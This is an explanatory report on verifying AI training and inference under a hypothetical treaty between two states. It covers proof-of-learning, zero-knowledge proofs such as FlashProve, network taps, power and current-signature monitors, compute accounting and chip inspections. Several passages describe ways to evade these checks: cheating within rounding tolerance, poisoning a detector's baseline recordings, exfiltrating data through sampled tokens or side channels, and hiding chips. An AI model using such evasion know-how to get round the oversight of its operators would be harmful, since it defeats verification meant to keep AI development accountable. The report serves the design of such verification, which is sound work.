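In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves the weights at intervals during training so that a checker can repeat some of the steps in between. Two years later, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapted the idea to international agreements. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the operator would keep a transcript of every run, with the data, the settings and the intermediate weights. The operator would have to produce a matching transcript for any snapshot inspectors found on a chip. The two sides would then confirm that the transcript leads to those weights and that no other valid transcript does.

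*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training behind scientific claims, has a detailed procedure for choosing what to repeat. Between A and B, it would work like this:

1. B divides the run into short segments. For each one, B records the weights and the training software's other working values at the start, the data used, and the weights at the end.
2. B combines the records in a hash tree and sends A the root.
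3. A random draw then selects the segments to check. The random number must not exist before B commits, so *SciCheck* suggests taking it from a public source, such as the next block of a blockchain.
4. A trusted cluster loads the starting weights of each selected segment, repeats the training steps on the committed data, and compares the result with the weights B recorded.

B can no longer train on the fourth data set between two segments, because each segment must start with exactly the weights the previous one ended with. A can check this from the hashes alone. B would have to disguise the extra training as part of a declared segment, and repeating that segment would give different weights.

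Suppose B declares a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 10,000 segments. By the sampling rule, A has to repeat 300 of them for a 95% chance of catching B if 1% are false. That is 3% of the run, which would take 1,000 H100s 31 days. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same 300 checks take only three days, but B has to save the weights ten times as often. If each saved state takes up 10 terabytes, the total is a million terabytes. *SciCheck* limits storage by holding a draw after each pass through the data and deleting the segments not selected. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so A and B would need more frequent draws. With a daily draw and a run on 10,000 chips, B would have to store about 10,000 terabytes at a time.

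B's best option is to cheat in very few segments. If one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 random checks have a 0.3% chance of including it. B could use that segment to replace the weights with those of a secretly trained model. But the weights would then change far more than in a normal segment, so A should also repeat the segments with the largest weight changes.

Repeating a segment requires B's weights, code and data, which B will not send to A's laboratories. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. In Cankaya's design, the evaluation runs on machines with no outside connection, and neither side has to trust the powerful chips that repeat the work. Separate, much simpler devices compute the hashes, compare the results and control what information leaves.

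Repeating a computation also repeats any trick in the code, such as copying finished weights out of the data. The results will still match, so A has to examine the code as well. Baker and colleagues list ways to detect code and data built to deceive this kind of check among the main unsolved problems.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the need for full checkpoints by computing a small fingerprint of the weights at every update. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors, hashes the products and adds the hash to a signed chain of records. A false update that leaves the products unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect when the verifier repeats a random sample of updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

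However, the program that signs these records runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract it. That assumption may be reasonable when the trainer is a researcher submitting a paper, but B's engineers could spend months reverse-engineering the program.

### Why repeated runs differ

Rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result, even if nobody cheated. Computers store the numbers in AI models with only a few significant digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding.

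A GPU splits long sums among many processing units, and the split can change from one run to the next. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) attribute differences between runs to the GPU model, its software version, and how several chips share the work, among other causes. They warn that tiny discrepancies can grow over many successive calculations. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a language model can give different answers to the same question even if it always picks the highest-scoring next word and runs on the user's own hardware.

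*SciCheck* therefore compares the two results by distance instead of requiring an exact match:

*δ* = ‖*W*′ − *W*<sub>end</sub>‖ / ‖*W*<sub>end</sub> − *W*<sub>start</sub>‖

Here *W*<sub>start</sub> and *W*<sub>end</sub> are the weights B recorded at the start and end of a segment, and *W*′ is the trusted cluster's result. The numerator measures how far *W*′ is from *W*<sub>end</sub>, and the denominator measures how far the weights moved during the segment. A has to set a limit on *δ*. If the limit is too low, honest runs fail, and if it is too high, B can alter the computation and still pass.

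### Cheating within the tolerance

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such a limit must allow for inference. They gave small language models three-token sequences (tokens are words or parts of words) and recorded the score each model assigned to every possible next token. Repeating the same calculation on a GPU changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while one step of further training on a single example changed them by at least 471. They recommend a limit of 15 to 20.

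That gap is wide enough to expose anyone who swapped in a cheaper model or retrained the approved one in the ordinary way. But B would search for a change that stays below the limit, like the targeted change by Liu and Tsai that a statistical comparison failed to detect.

In training, B can also repeat a small deviation many times. Suppose A accepts a *δ* of 1%. If B pushes the weights in the same direction by that amount in each of 10,000 segments, every segment passes, but the pushes add up to as much movement as 100 whole segments. Such a push may be too weak to teach the model anything useful, but A would have to confirm that by experiment before relying on the limit.

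A and B could remove the tolerance by making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. B's software would have to fix the order of every sum, which usually slows it down, and the trusted cluster would need the same type of chip and the same software. Exact repeatability also reduces the computation needed to settle disputes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for two computers that report different answers. They search for the first step on which they disagree, halving the range in each round, and a referee then repeats only that step. For a computation of a trillion steps, the search takes about 40 rounds.

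### Fingerprints of a model's answers

Checking an answer takes much less computing than producing it. A language model writes one token at a time and needs a new pass through the network for each. The checker already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in a single pass, which uses a GPU far more efficiently.

Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, takes advantage of this. As the model answers, the server records the largest values in the model's last internal layer, because rounding disturbs these least. It compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the same model on the question and answer and compares the largest values it gets with the recorded ones, allowing for small errors. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original inference. In tests with three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion weights and thousands of answers, TOPLOC detected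 every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

The fingerprint of a 1,024-token answer is about 8 kilobytes, so B could store a million such fingerprints in about 8 gigabytes. But the checker needs the model's weights, so checks on a secret model have to run in the trusted cluster. Ong and colleagues leave some common inference shortcuts to future work, including 8-bit arithmetic and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check.

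Pal and colleagues let the user check the provider's work without recomputing the answer. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted request and compares the model's scores for them with a list calculated in advance. The provider cannot tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the right model on all of them. On one model with 7 billion weights, a version of this method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system available for comparison. The method assumes that the weights are public and that a trusted party has prepared the list. B's weights are secret, so A would first need the trusted cluster to prepare the list.

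In Anchuri and colleagues' method, B commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation in a hash tree. The verifier then follows a few random paths from the answer back to the question, and B reveals only the values along them. This takes milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. Each check is less likely than a full proof to expose a false answer, but repeated checks raise the chance of detection. The method therefore suits an operator like B, who answers many questions and has a lot to lose from being caught. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, several obvious ways of forging the values failed, though a state would probably try less obvious ones.

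Randomness complicates all these methods. A language model normally picks the next token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Pal and colleagues point out that a provider can choose any token with a non-zero probability and claim it was picked at random. B could use this freedom to smuggle data out of a data centre in ordinary-looking answers. To prevent this, B could commit to its random numbers before it sees the question. Pal and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof for just this step, which is small enough that proving it takes little computation.

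### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets A check B's calculation without repeating it or seeing the weights. B can prove any true statement but has practically no chance of proving a false one.

These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose B claims that *Z* is the product of the matrices *X* and *Y*. A can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

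*Zr* = *X*(*Yr*)

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, calculating *Z* the usual way takes a trillion multiplications, but this test takes 300 million. If even one entry of *Z* is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. When the arithmetic has *p* possible values, a wrong *Z* passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

This test requires A to see the matrices. In a full proof system, B first commits to the weights and to every intermediate result. A hash of these commitments then determines the random challenges, so B cannot choose convenient ones. B answers the challenges with a few numbers that A can check against the commitments. For functions other than sums and products, B shows that each result appears in a public table of correct values. The system also masks the numbers that A receives, so they reveal nothing about the weights.

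Zero-knowledge systems for language models usually work with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order, so the proof needs no tolerance for rounding. It also doesn't matter which chips B uses or who made them, because a compromised chip cannot make a false calculation pass. For A and B, this is the main advantage over attestation and re-execution.

### FlashProve

For years, these proofs took far too much computing to be practical for large models. In early 2025, Ong and colleagues wrote that a proof usually took 100 to 10,000 times as much computing as the original calculation. They cited a system that took 986 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days.

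On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced an answer. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 17 billion, for each token. The computation needed for a proof grows with the weights used rather than with all 400 billion.

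The provider first computes a commitment to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

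The Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) explains what these numbers measure. The speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests. Each batch takes about 223 seconds, while a single request takes about 58 seconds. The main test checked only the first token of each answer, but checking every token did not take measurably longer. The overhead of 72 to 94 times is relative to processing the complete text in one pass. Generating an answer token by token takes more GPU time, so the relative overhead would be lower in a real service.

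An earlier open-source system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove a pass through the same model for 1,000 tokens, and its proof was 93.6 gigabytes. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so FlashProve's better hardware explains some of the difference in speed, but it doesn't explain why FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller.

| | TOPLOC | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the tests | About 10 billion weights | 400 billion weights |
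| Checker needs the weights | Yes | No |
| Evidence for 1,024 tokens | About 8 kilobytes | 18.78 megabytes |
| Extra work for the operator | Very little | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference |
| Time to check | Up to 100 times faster than the original inference | About 17 seconds without a GPU |
| Tolerance for rounding | Yes | No |

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, so B could do forbidden work in longer requests, which A could not yet ask B to prove. It also proves only the answers of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. If B serves users with ordinary rounded arithmetic, some honest answers will differ from that version's, and B will have no valid proof for them. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), which many developers also keep secret.

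The FlashProve team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that the protocol rejects false statements and does not leak the weights. However, Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match exactly. An error in the program that checks proofs could let B cheat. The program that creates proofs has not been formally verified, and an error there could leak B's weights to A. Both sides therefore have reason to examine the code, which is public.

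*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve commits to the weights using hashes, which Anthropic says makes it resistant to quantum computers. Like hash trees, FlashProve is probably also safe from the weaknesses announced in December 2026.

### Proving a random sample

A does not need a proof for every answer. Suppose B handles a million requests and commits to all the questions and answers in a hash tree. A then picks 0.1% of them at random, and B has to prove those 1,000. At 72 to 94 times the cost of ordinary inference, the proofs add

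0.001 × 72 = 7.2% to 0.001 × 94 = 9.4%

to B's computing for these requests. If B used an unapproved model for 1% of them, the chance that all 1,000 proofs miss the substitution is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. One H100 could produce the proofs in less than three hours, and A could check them on one ordinary computer in about five.

The relative overhead is much smaller for a much larger service. If B handled a billion requests, 1,000 proofs would give the same chance of detection and add less than 0.01% to its computing.

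Rare substitutions are harder to find. If B used the unapproved model for 0.1% of its answers, 1,000 proofs would have a 63% chance of catching it. If B used it for only ten answers in a million, the chance would be 1%. Sampling is therefore a good way to enforce a rule about which model a service generally runs, but it would probably miss a handful of dangerous requests.

B may have its own reasons to accept such a system. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. The proofs could match the running model to the tested one and help the developer detect tampering by an employee or intruder. But FlashProve produces its proof after the answer, so a user may act on a false answer before anyone detects it.

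### How far proofs of training have come

A proof of inference starts from the finished weights and does not show how B trained them. The model could have learned from the fourth data set, and every proof about its answers would still be valid.

Proving the training itself is much harder. For each step, B would have to prove that it correctly ran the model on the data, calculated the gradient and updated the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. Liu and Sharma cite a newer system that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger and processes far more data in each step.

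Proving a whole training run would be impractical even if the overhead fell to that of FlashProve's proofs of inference. A fleet of 1.7 million H100s could complete a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 15 hours. Proving every step would take 72 to 94 times as long, occupying the same fleet for 44 to 58 days.

B could instead prove a random sample of steps. If the run had a million steps of equal size, proving 300 of them at FlashProve's relative overhead would add only 2% to 3% to the computing. B would have to commit to the weights after every step, as Liu and Sharma's fingerprints partly do, and recover the exact weights for each selected step by repeating training from the last saved copy. Nobody has yet achieved that overhead for training a large model, so this is a research target that A and B could not use today.

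Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a property of the finished model. A first chooses what to measure and what result is acceptable. A reveals the test questions only after B commits to the weights, so B cannot adjust the model to them. B calculates the score and proves that the committed weights produce it. For the parts of the calculation the prototype covers, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A could check the result in less than half a second.

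This could give A some evidence about the fourth data set. A language model that has memorised a text in training tends to predict it unusually well. After B commits, A could choose a paper on dangerous pathogens and ask for a proof of how well the model predicts it. A very good prediction would be grounds for suspicion, but a poor one would not clear B, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it.

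For now, A has to check training by re-executing it, but can begin to check inference with zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya's design uses isolated clusters as the first choice for evaluating evidence, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

### Computing outside the record

A valid proof of inference shows that the committed model gives a certain answer to a certain question, but not which chip did the work, when, or how often. B could record the same question a million times, calculate the answer once, and claim a million requests' worth of chip time. A can search the records for exact copies, but B could also give a million different questions the same long opening, which a server has to process only once.

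Anthropic proposes using the proofs to help slow the development of more powerful AI. Governments could require companies to use certain hardware only for inference, and regulators could use the proofs to check that the chips were serving approved models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). But as 孙 notes, proofs that inference took place cannot rule out that the company was training another model at the same time. B could answer all its users with half of its fleet, prove any answer A picked, and train the forbidden model on the other half. To notice this, A needs to know how much work the whole fleet did.

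## Monitoring devices outside the chip

The chips could report how much work they did, but B may have altered them or found a flaw that makes their reports worthless. A could instead attach separate devices to the network cables and the power supply. Much recent research takes this approach. It has the advantages of a retrofit and lets each side build its own devices.

Cankaya designed a system of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the working paper, Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust, noting that three decades of work on nuclear arms control produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors and compares their results with the other side's. The shared parts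 are simple optical components such as fibre splitters, which divide a beam of light between two cables. In its simplest form, a splitter is two strands of glass fused together. It contains no electronics, and either side can inspect it under a microscope.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse already uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Telephone companies use taps for lawful surveillance.

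The taps in the MIRI design sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside and hash the traffic, as in the scheme by Cankaya and colleagues. A can check whether the declared jobs explain the traffic by having a sample of them re-executed. If every message that left the servers matches what the approved model would have answered, then B sent out nothing over these cables from any other work the servers did.

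A group used for inference can be as small as a few hundred chips, because the heaviest traffic stays inside it. A group of 500 H100s would take more than six years to finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about twice the chips' working life. B would therefore have to link many groups, and the updates they exchanged would pass through the taps.

Permitted training is harder to monitor. Either the group has to include the whole training cluster, or A needs taps on the much faster links between the chips, and those taps could probably record only random samples. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

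Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in starting with a simpler rule, under which monitored chips may only run permitted models. Lui warns against relying on this rule alone. The rule would support a pause in training, but A and B want to allow training up to a limit, so they need checks on both inference and training.

### From the cable to the verdict

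The MIRI design separates collecting evidence from examining it. The taps are simple devices with fixed functions and no software to attack. The complicated analysis takes place in an isolated area inside B's data centre, on a small sample of the records. The data move as follows:

1. A user's question enters a group of B's servers, and the answer leaves over the same cable. The tap copies both, along with all the other traffic.
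2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches and sends out only the hashes. It cannot distinguish a question from a software update.
3. Both sides receive and store the hashes. B recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
4. B keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. A later picks some of the hashes and sends its choice to the isolated area over a one-way link.
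6. B supplies the matching traffic, and splitters feed it to three small clusters. A trusts one of them, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
7. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and B's list, repeats the computation, and tests whether the agreement allows the job.
8. The verdict leaves the area only if the three clusters agree. If they find no problem, it contains little more than the hashes they checked.

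A device built by A could leak B's secrets through tiny variations in the timing or light of its signals. All messages to A therefore pass through a gateway that B controls. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and it forwards the messages in batches. B could use the gateway to alter the messages, so a splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to A's device for comparison.

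A simpler device holds B's claimed result and compares it with the output of the powerful chips that repeat the work. Those chips never receive the claimed result, so even a compromised chip can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

If B cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, B may have lied or the equipment may be faulty. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the area and an investigation begins. A could deliberately cause disagreements to get secret information out of the area, since each one can carry a single bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

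Three clusters give little protection if they all share the same flaw, so their critical parts need different suppliers and mostly different software. Leaks are also more dangerous here than elsewhere, because A's programmable machines handle B's weights and customer data. But the area might fit into three server racks, which guards can watch much more closely than an entire data centre.

### Routes around the taps

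A tap misses data that leaves by another route. B could try to send data out of the servers by radio, sound or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block these routes completely and instead aims to keep them below a few kilobits per second with enclosures, power-line filters and jamming.

At 1,000 bits per second, B would need about 250 years to smuggle out a terabyte of weights. Groups of servers also could not train a large model together over such a slow connection. But it could carry about 1.8 million words of plain text a day, so the limit would protect poorly against someone secretly asking a model for advice, even though it would protect well against secret large-scale training.

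A could also test what the servers hold in memory. A device fills the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it with a very short deadline. If B had kept a hidden model there, some of the random data would have to be stored elsewhere, and fetching it would take longer. The test also wipes the memory. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole group of servers and hours for their disks. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a device can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

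### A guard processor beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design proposed in April 2025, places the monitor much closer to the computation. It adds a guard processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-responding enclosure. The guard processor monitors the chip's work and checks it against the agreed rules. The design is flexible because a software update can change those rules.

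From this position, the guard processor can observe the exchanges between chips that reveal training, which a tap at the edge of the group misses. It can also block a forbidden job immediately, whereas the MIRI system detects the job afterwards. However, every chip needs its own guard and an enclosure that a state cannot open without being detected.

The two designs differ most in whom the parties have to trust. Under FlexHEG, A and B would both rely on the same guard processor, and whoever approved its updates would have power over every chip. FlexHEG would therefore let both sides examine the processor. If Cankaya is right about the history of nuclear verification, this can work only with a very simple processor, and a processor that interprets complicated rules about AI may not be simple enough. Taps are therefore the more realistic choice for an early agreement, although they would not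 let A stop a forbidden run.

### How much work a power meter can hide

Every calculation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable gives A a measurement that B's software cannot falsify. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how tightly such a measurement limits hidden work. They split the energy *E* that a chip uses into three parts:

*E* = *r*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub> + *r*<sub>h</sub>*C*<sub>h</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>

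Here *C*<sub>d</sub> and *C*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*<sub>d</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> are the energy each one takes, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the energy for everything else, such as cooling and idling. A sees only *E*. The energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which B controls. The same *E* can therefore come from a few operations that each take a lot of energy or many that each take little.

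Calculations from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, the meter reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the same time. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It assumes that every unknown quantity takes the value most favourable to B, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule constructed to hide work still hid at least 41% of what the chip could do at full speed.

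A meter alone is therefore nearly useless for compute accounting, but it becomes much more useful if A can also rerun the declared work and measure the resources it should have used. Under the strictest conditions considered, the hidden share of compute fell to 5.9%. If that held for B's fleet of 1.7 million H100s, the hidden compute would still be enough for about 30 forbidden runs a year.

### Recognising permitted work by its current

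The electric current a chip draws also fluctuates in a pattern that depends on the kind of work it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. During the recordings, the chip answered requests, sat idle, trained a model or did work unrelated to AI. The recordings also covered five strategies for disguising training.

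Earlier detectors learned from examples of AI training. Kimpson cites two that were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but one caught only 43% of training when it was disguised in a way the detector's examples didn't include. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work, which in this study meant inference and idle time. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows, described the fluctuations in each with 25 numbers, and scored how much each window differed from permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work exceeded it.

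The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including the disguised training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive, overlapping windows exceeded the threshold. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

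These results are very good for a detector that had never seen an example of training, but they come from one chip and one model. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. Kimpson also did not adapt the disguises to the detector, as B would after practising on a copy, and left out the disguise that had worked best against the earlier detectors.

The recordings of permitted work are a weak point because A has to make them on B's chips. If they leave out a type of permitted work, A will notice because the monitor will raise false alarms. When the recordings covered only one kind of inference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if B secretly trains a model while A is recording, the detector can learn to classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work, so A sees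 no sign of a problem. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the detector's threshold, the detector completely missed the best-hidden training run.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson set the detector's threshold using idle time but left idle time out of the recordings used to train it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during permitted work.

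A would therefore have to witness the recordings and make sure that B trains nothing during them. A should also spread the recordings over several days, since a detector based on a few minutes of one day's inference flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A can then run known training to check that the monitor flags it. Passing this test is not conclusive, because a monitor with a corrupted threshold still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The test training therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training would.

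### False alarms in a large data centre

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If 10,000 chips raised alarms at the same rate, A would receive

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,136

false alarms an hour, or about one every three seconds. No team of inspectors could investigate them all.

One alarm is too little evidence to estimate a rate precisely, though. It came during 8.35 hours of idle time, and there were none in the 0.475 hours of inference. Kimpson puts the 95% upper limits at 0.6 alarms an hour for an idle chip and 6.3 for one doing inference, or 6,000 and 63,000 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. The real rates could be much lower, and longer recordings would establish them with little effort.

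A could reduce the problem by looking for alarms that occur together. If a false alarm lasted ten seconds, about three of the 10,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, whereas a forbidden run on all of them would set off thousands of alarms at once. A could ignore fewer than 100 simultaneous alarms and still notice the run. This assumes that false alarms on different chips are unrelated, which would not be true if, for example, B installed new inference software everywhere on the same day. A could also use a single sensor for a whole data centre. Kimpson cites a study in which this method detected hidden training, but only in simulated power data.

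An alarm also does not prove that B trained a model. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. To keep such alarms rare, B would have to declare every kind of work its chips do.

### Compute accounting

Taps and sensors provide evidence about particular jobs and chips. In compute accounting, the verifier adds up this evidence for the whole fleet and looks for a gap:

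*U* = *NT* − *D* − *I*

Here *N* is the number of chips and *T* is the number of hours, so *NT* is the total chip-hours available. *D* is the chip time that declared jobs used, *I* is idle chip time, and *U* is unexplained chip time. B's 1.7 million H100s provide 571 million chip-hours in two weeks. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 28 million of them, or 4.9%.

B can make the gap look smaller by exaggerating how long its jobs took or by reporting busy chips as idle. To check job times, Cankaya suggests simulating the hardware and comparing the time and memory a job should need with the answers it produced. A current sensor could help check whether chips are idle, since a chip that is training draws current differently from an idle one. A also has to know *N*, and Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats the search for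 hidden computing as one of the task's two parts. Taps do not help with that search, and the design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared data centres.

Under the most detailed recent proposal for such accounts, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), AI companies that promise to slow down would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. A company would log each job's chip-hours, user, chip type and, depending on the job, the model or data involved. AI models and staff would then sort the jobs into categories, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities.

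In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that now spends 66% of its computing on capabilities would cut that share to 20% and raise the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The categories are hard to define, because research on safety can also make a model more capable. They are particularly worried about companies that misclassify such work or use computing they haven't recorded, since companies can do either without deliberately lying.

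They do not think logs and an ordinary audit would be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. Nobody has tested this on a working system. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

If the 6% refers to all of a company's computing, it is small enough to distinguish a company that uses 66% of its computing for capabilities from one that uses 20%. It is less suitable for enforcing a strict cap, because a company that reported 15%, a cap that Larsen and Dean consider, might be using 21%. It is too large for the agreement between A and B, because the forbidden run takes up only 4.9% of a two-week account. A would have to find that run by examining jobs, and use the accounts to limit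 how many such runs B could hide.

### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have built and tested several parts of these systems, but nobody has yet assembled a complete one. Amodo Design has compared the reliability and delay of different types of network tap, run a first test of memory wiping, and hosted the H200 and its sensor for Kimpson's experiment. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces the rounding errors of a model with 4 billion weights, so that re-execution can give identical answers. The software is a proof of concept and is not yet fast.

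Researchers have largely solved the problem of hashing traffic at full network speed with simple circuits, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that does it. A team at Rice University built a filter that removes hidden messages from the timing and address information of network traffic. The filter runs on a programmable switch, but a treaty would probably need a version with its functions permanently wired in, which does not exist. Cankaya also lists installing and powering taps as open problems.

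The field is small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers, and the meeting covered in *AViD Workshop 2026* brought together just over 100 people from all branches of AI verification. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months of an agreement, using parts that factories already make. That seems plausible for the taps, but no one has seriously tried to defeat the design as a whole.

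*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better devices would allow the data centres to run again, but inspectors would still have to make sure that B had not laid a second cable around the tap.

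## Inspectors in the data centre

Suppose A sends inspectors to a building where B has declared 100,000 H100s. They can look for that second cable, count the chips, test them and question the people who run them. No such inspections exist for AI yet, so the details of a visit have to come from proposals, nuclear practice and export-control cases.

### The register

The team needs B's inventory before arriving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a much stricter limit than the one between A and B. It gives each state 120 days to submit a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and requires an update at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. B must announce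 any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips stay on the register until they are destroyed under supervision, because otherwise B could write off 1,000 working chips as scrap and send them to a secret site.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a similar system that also registers the machines that make chips. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage or destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would break the agreement, so A would not have to establish what B was using it for.

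### Counting and identifying chips

A draws a random sample from the register only after B has signed it. If 1% of the 100,000 chips are missing or replaced, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% are missing or replaced, it takes about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. At ten minutes per check, five inspectors would need ten hours each for the smaller sample and 100 hours each for the larger one.

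The chips usually sit eight to a server, and B would probably remove whole servers. The inspectors should therefore pick one chip in each of 300 servers. Testing every chip in 38 servers would save time and cover slightly more chips, but it would reduce their chance of finding a missing server to about 32%.

The sample size A needs depends on what B could do with the missing chips. With 1,000 chips, the forbidden run would take more than three years. To finish it in 116 days, B would have to remove 10,000 chips, a tenth of those in the building, and A would probably detect that with 29 checks. B could instead take about 590 chips from each of 17 such buildings. A would then need about 508 checks in total, and should spread them over all 17 buildings in case B had removed chips from only one.

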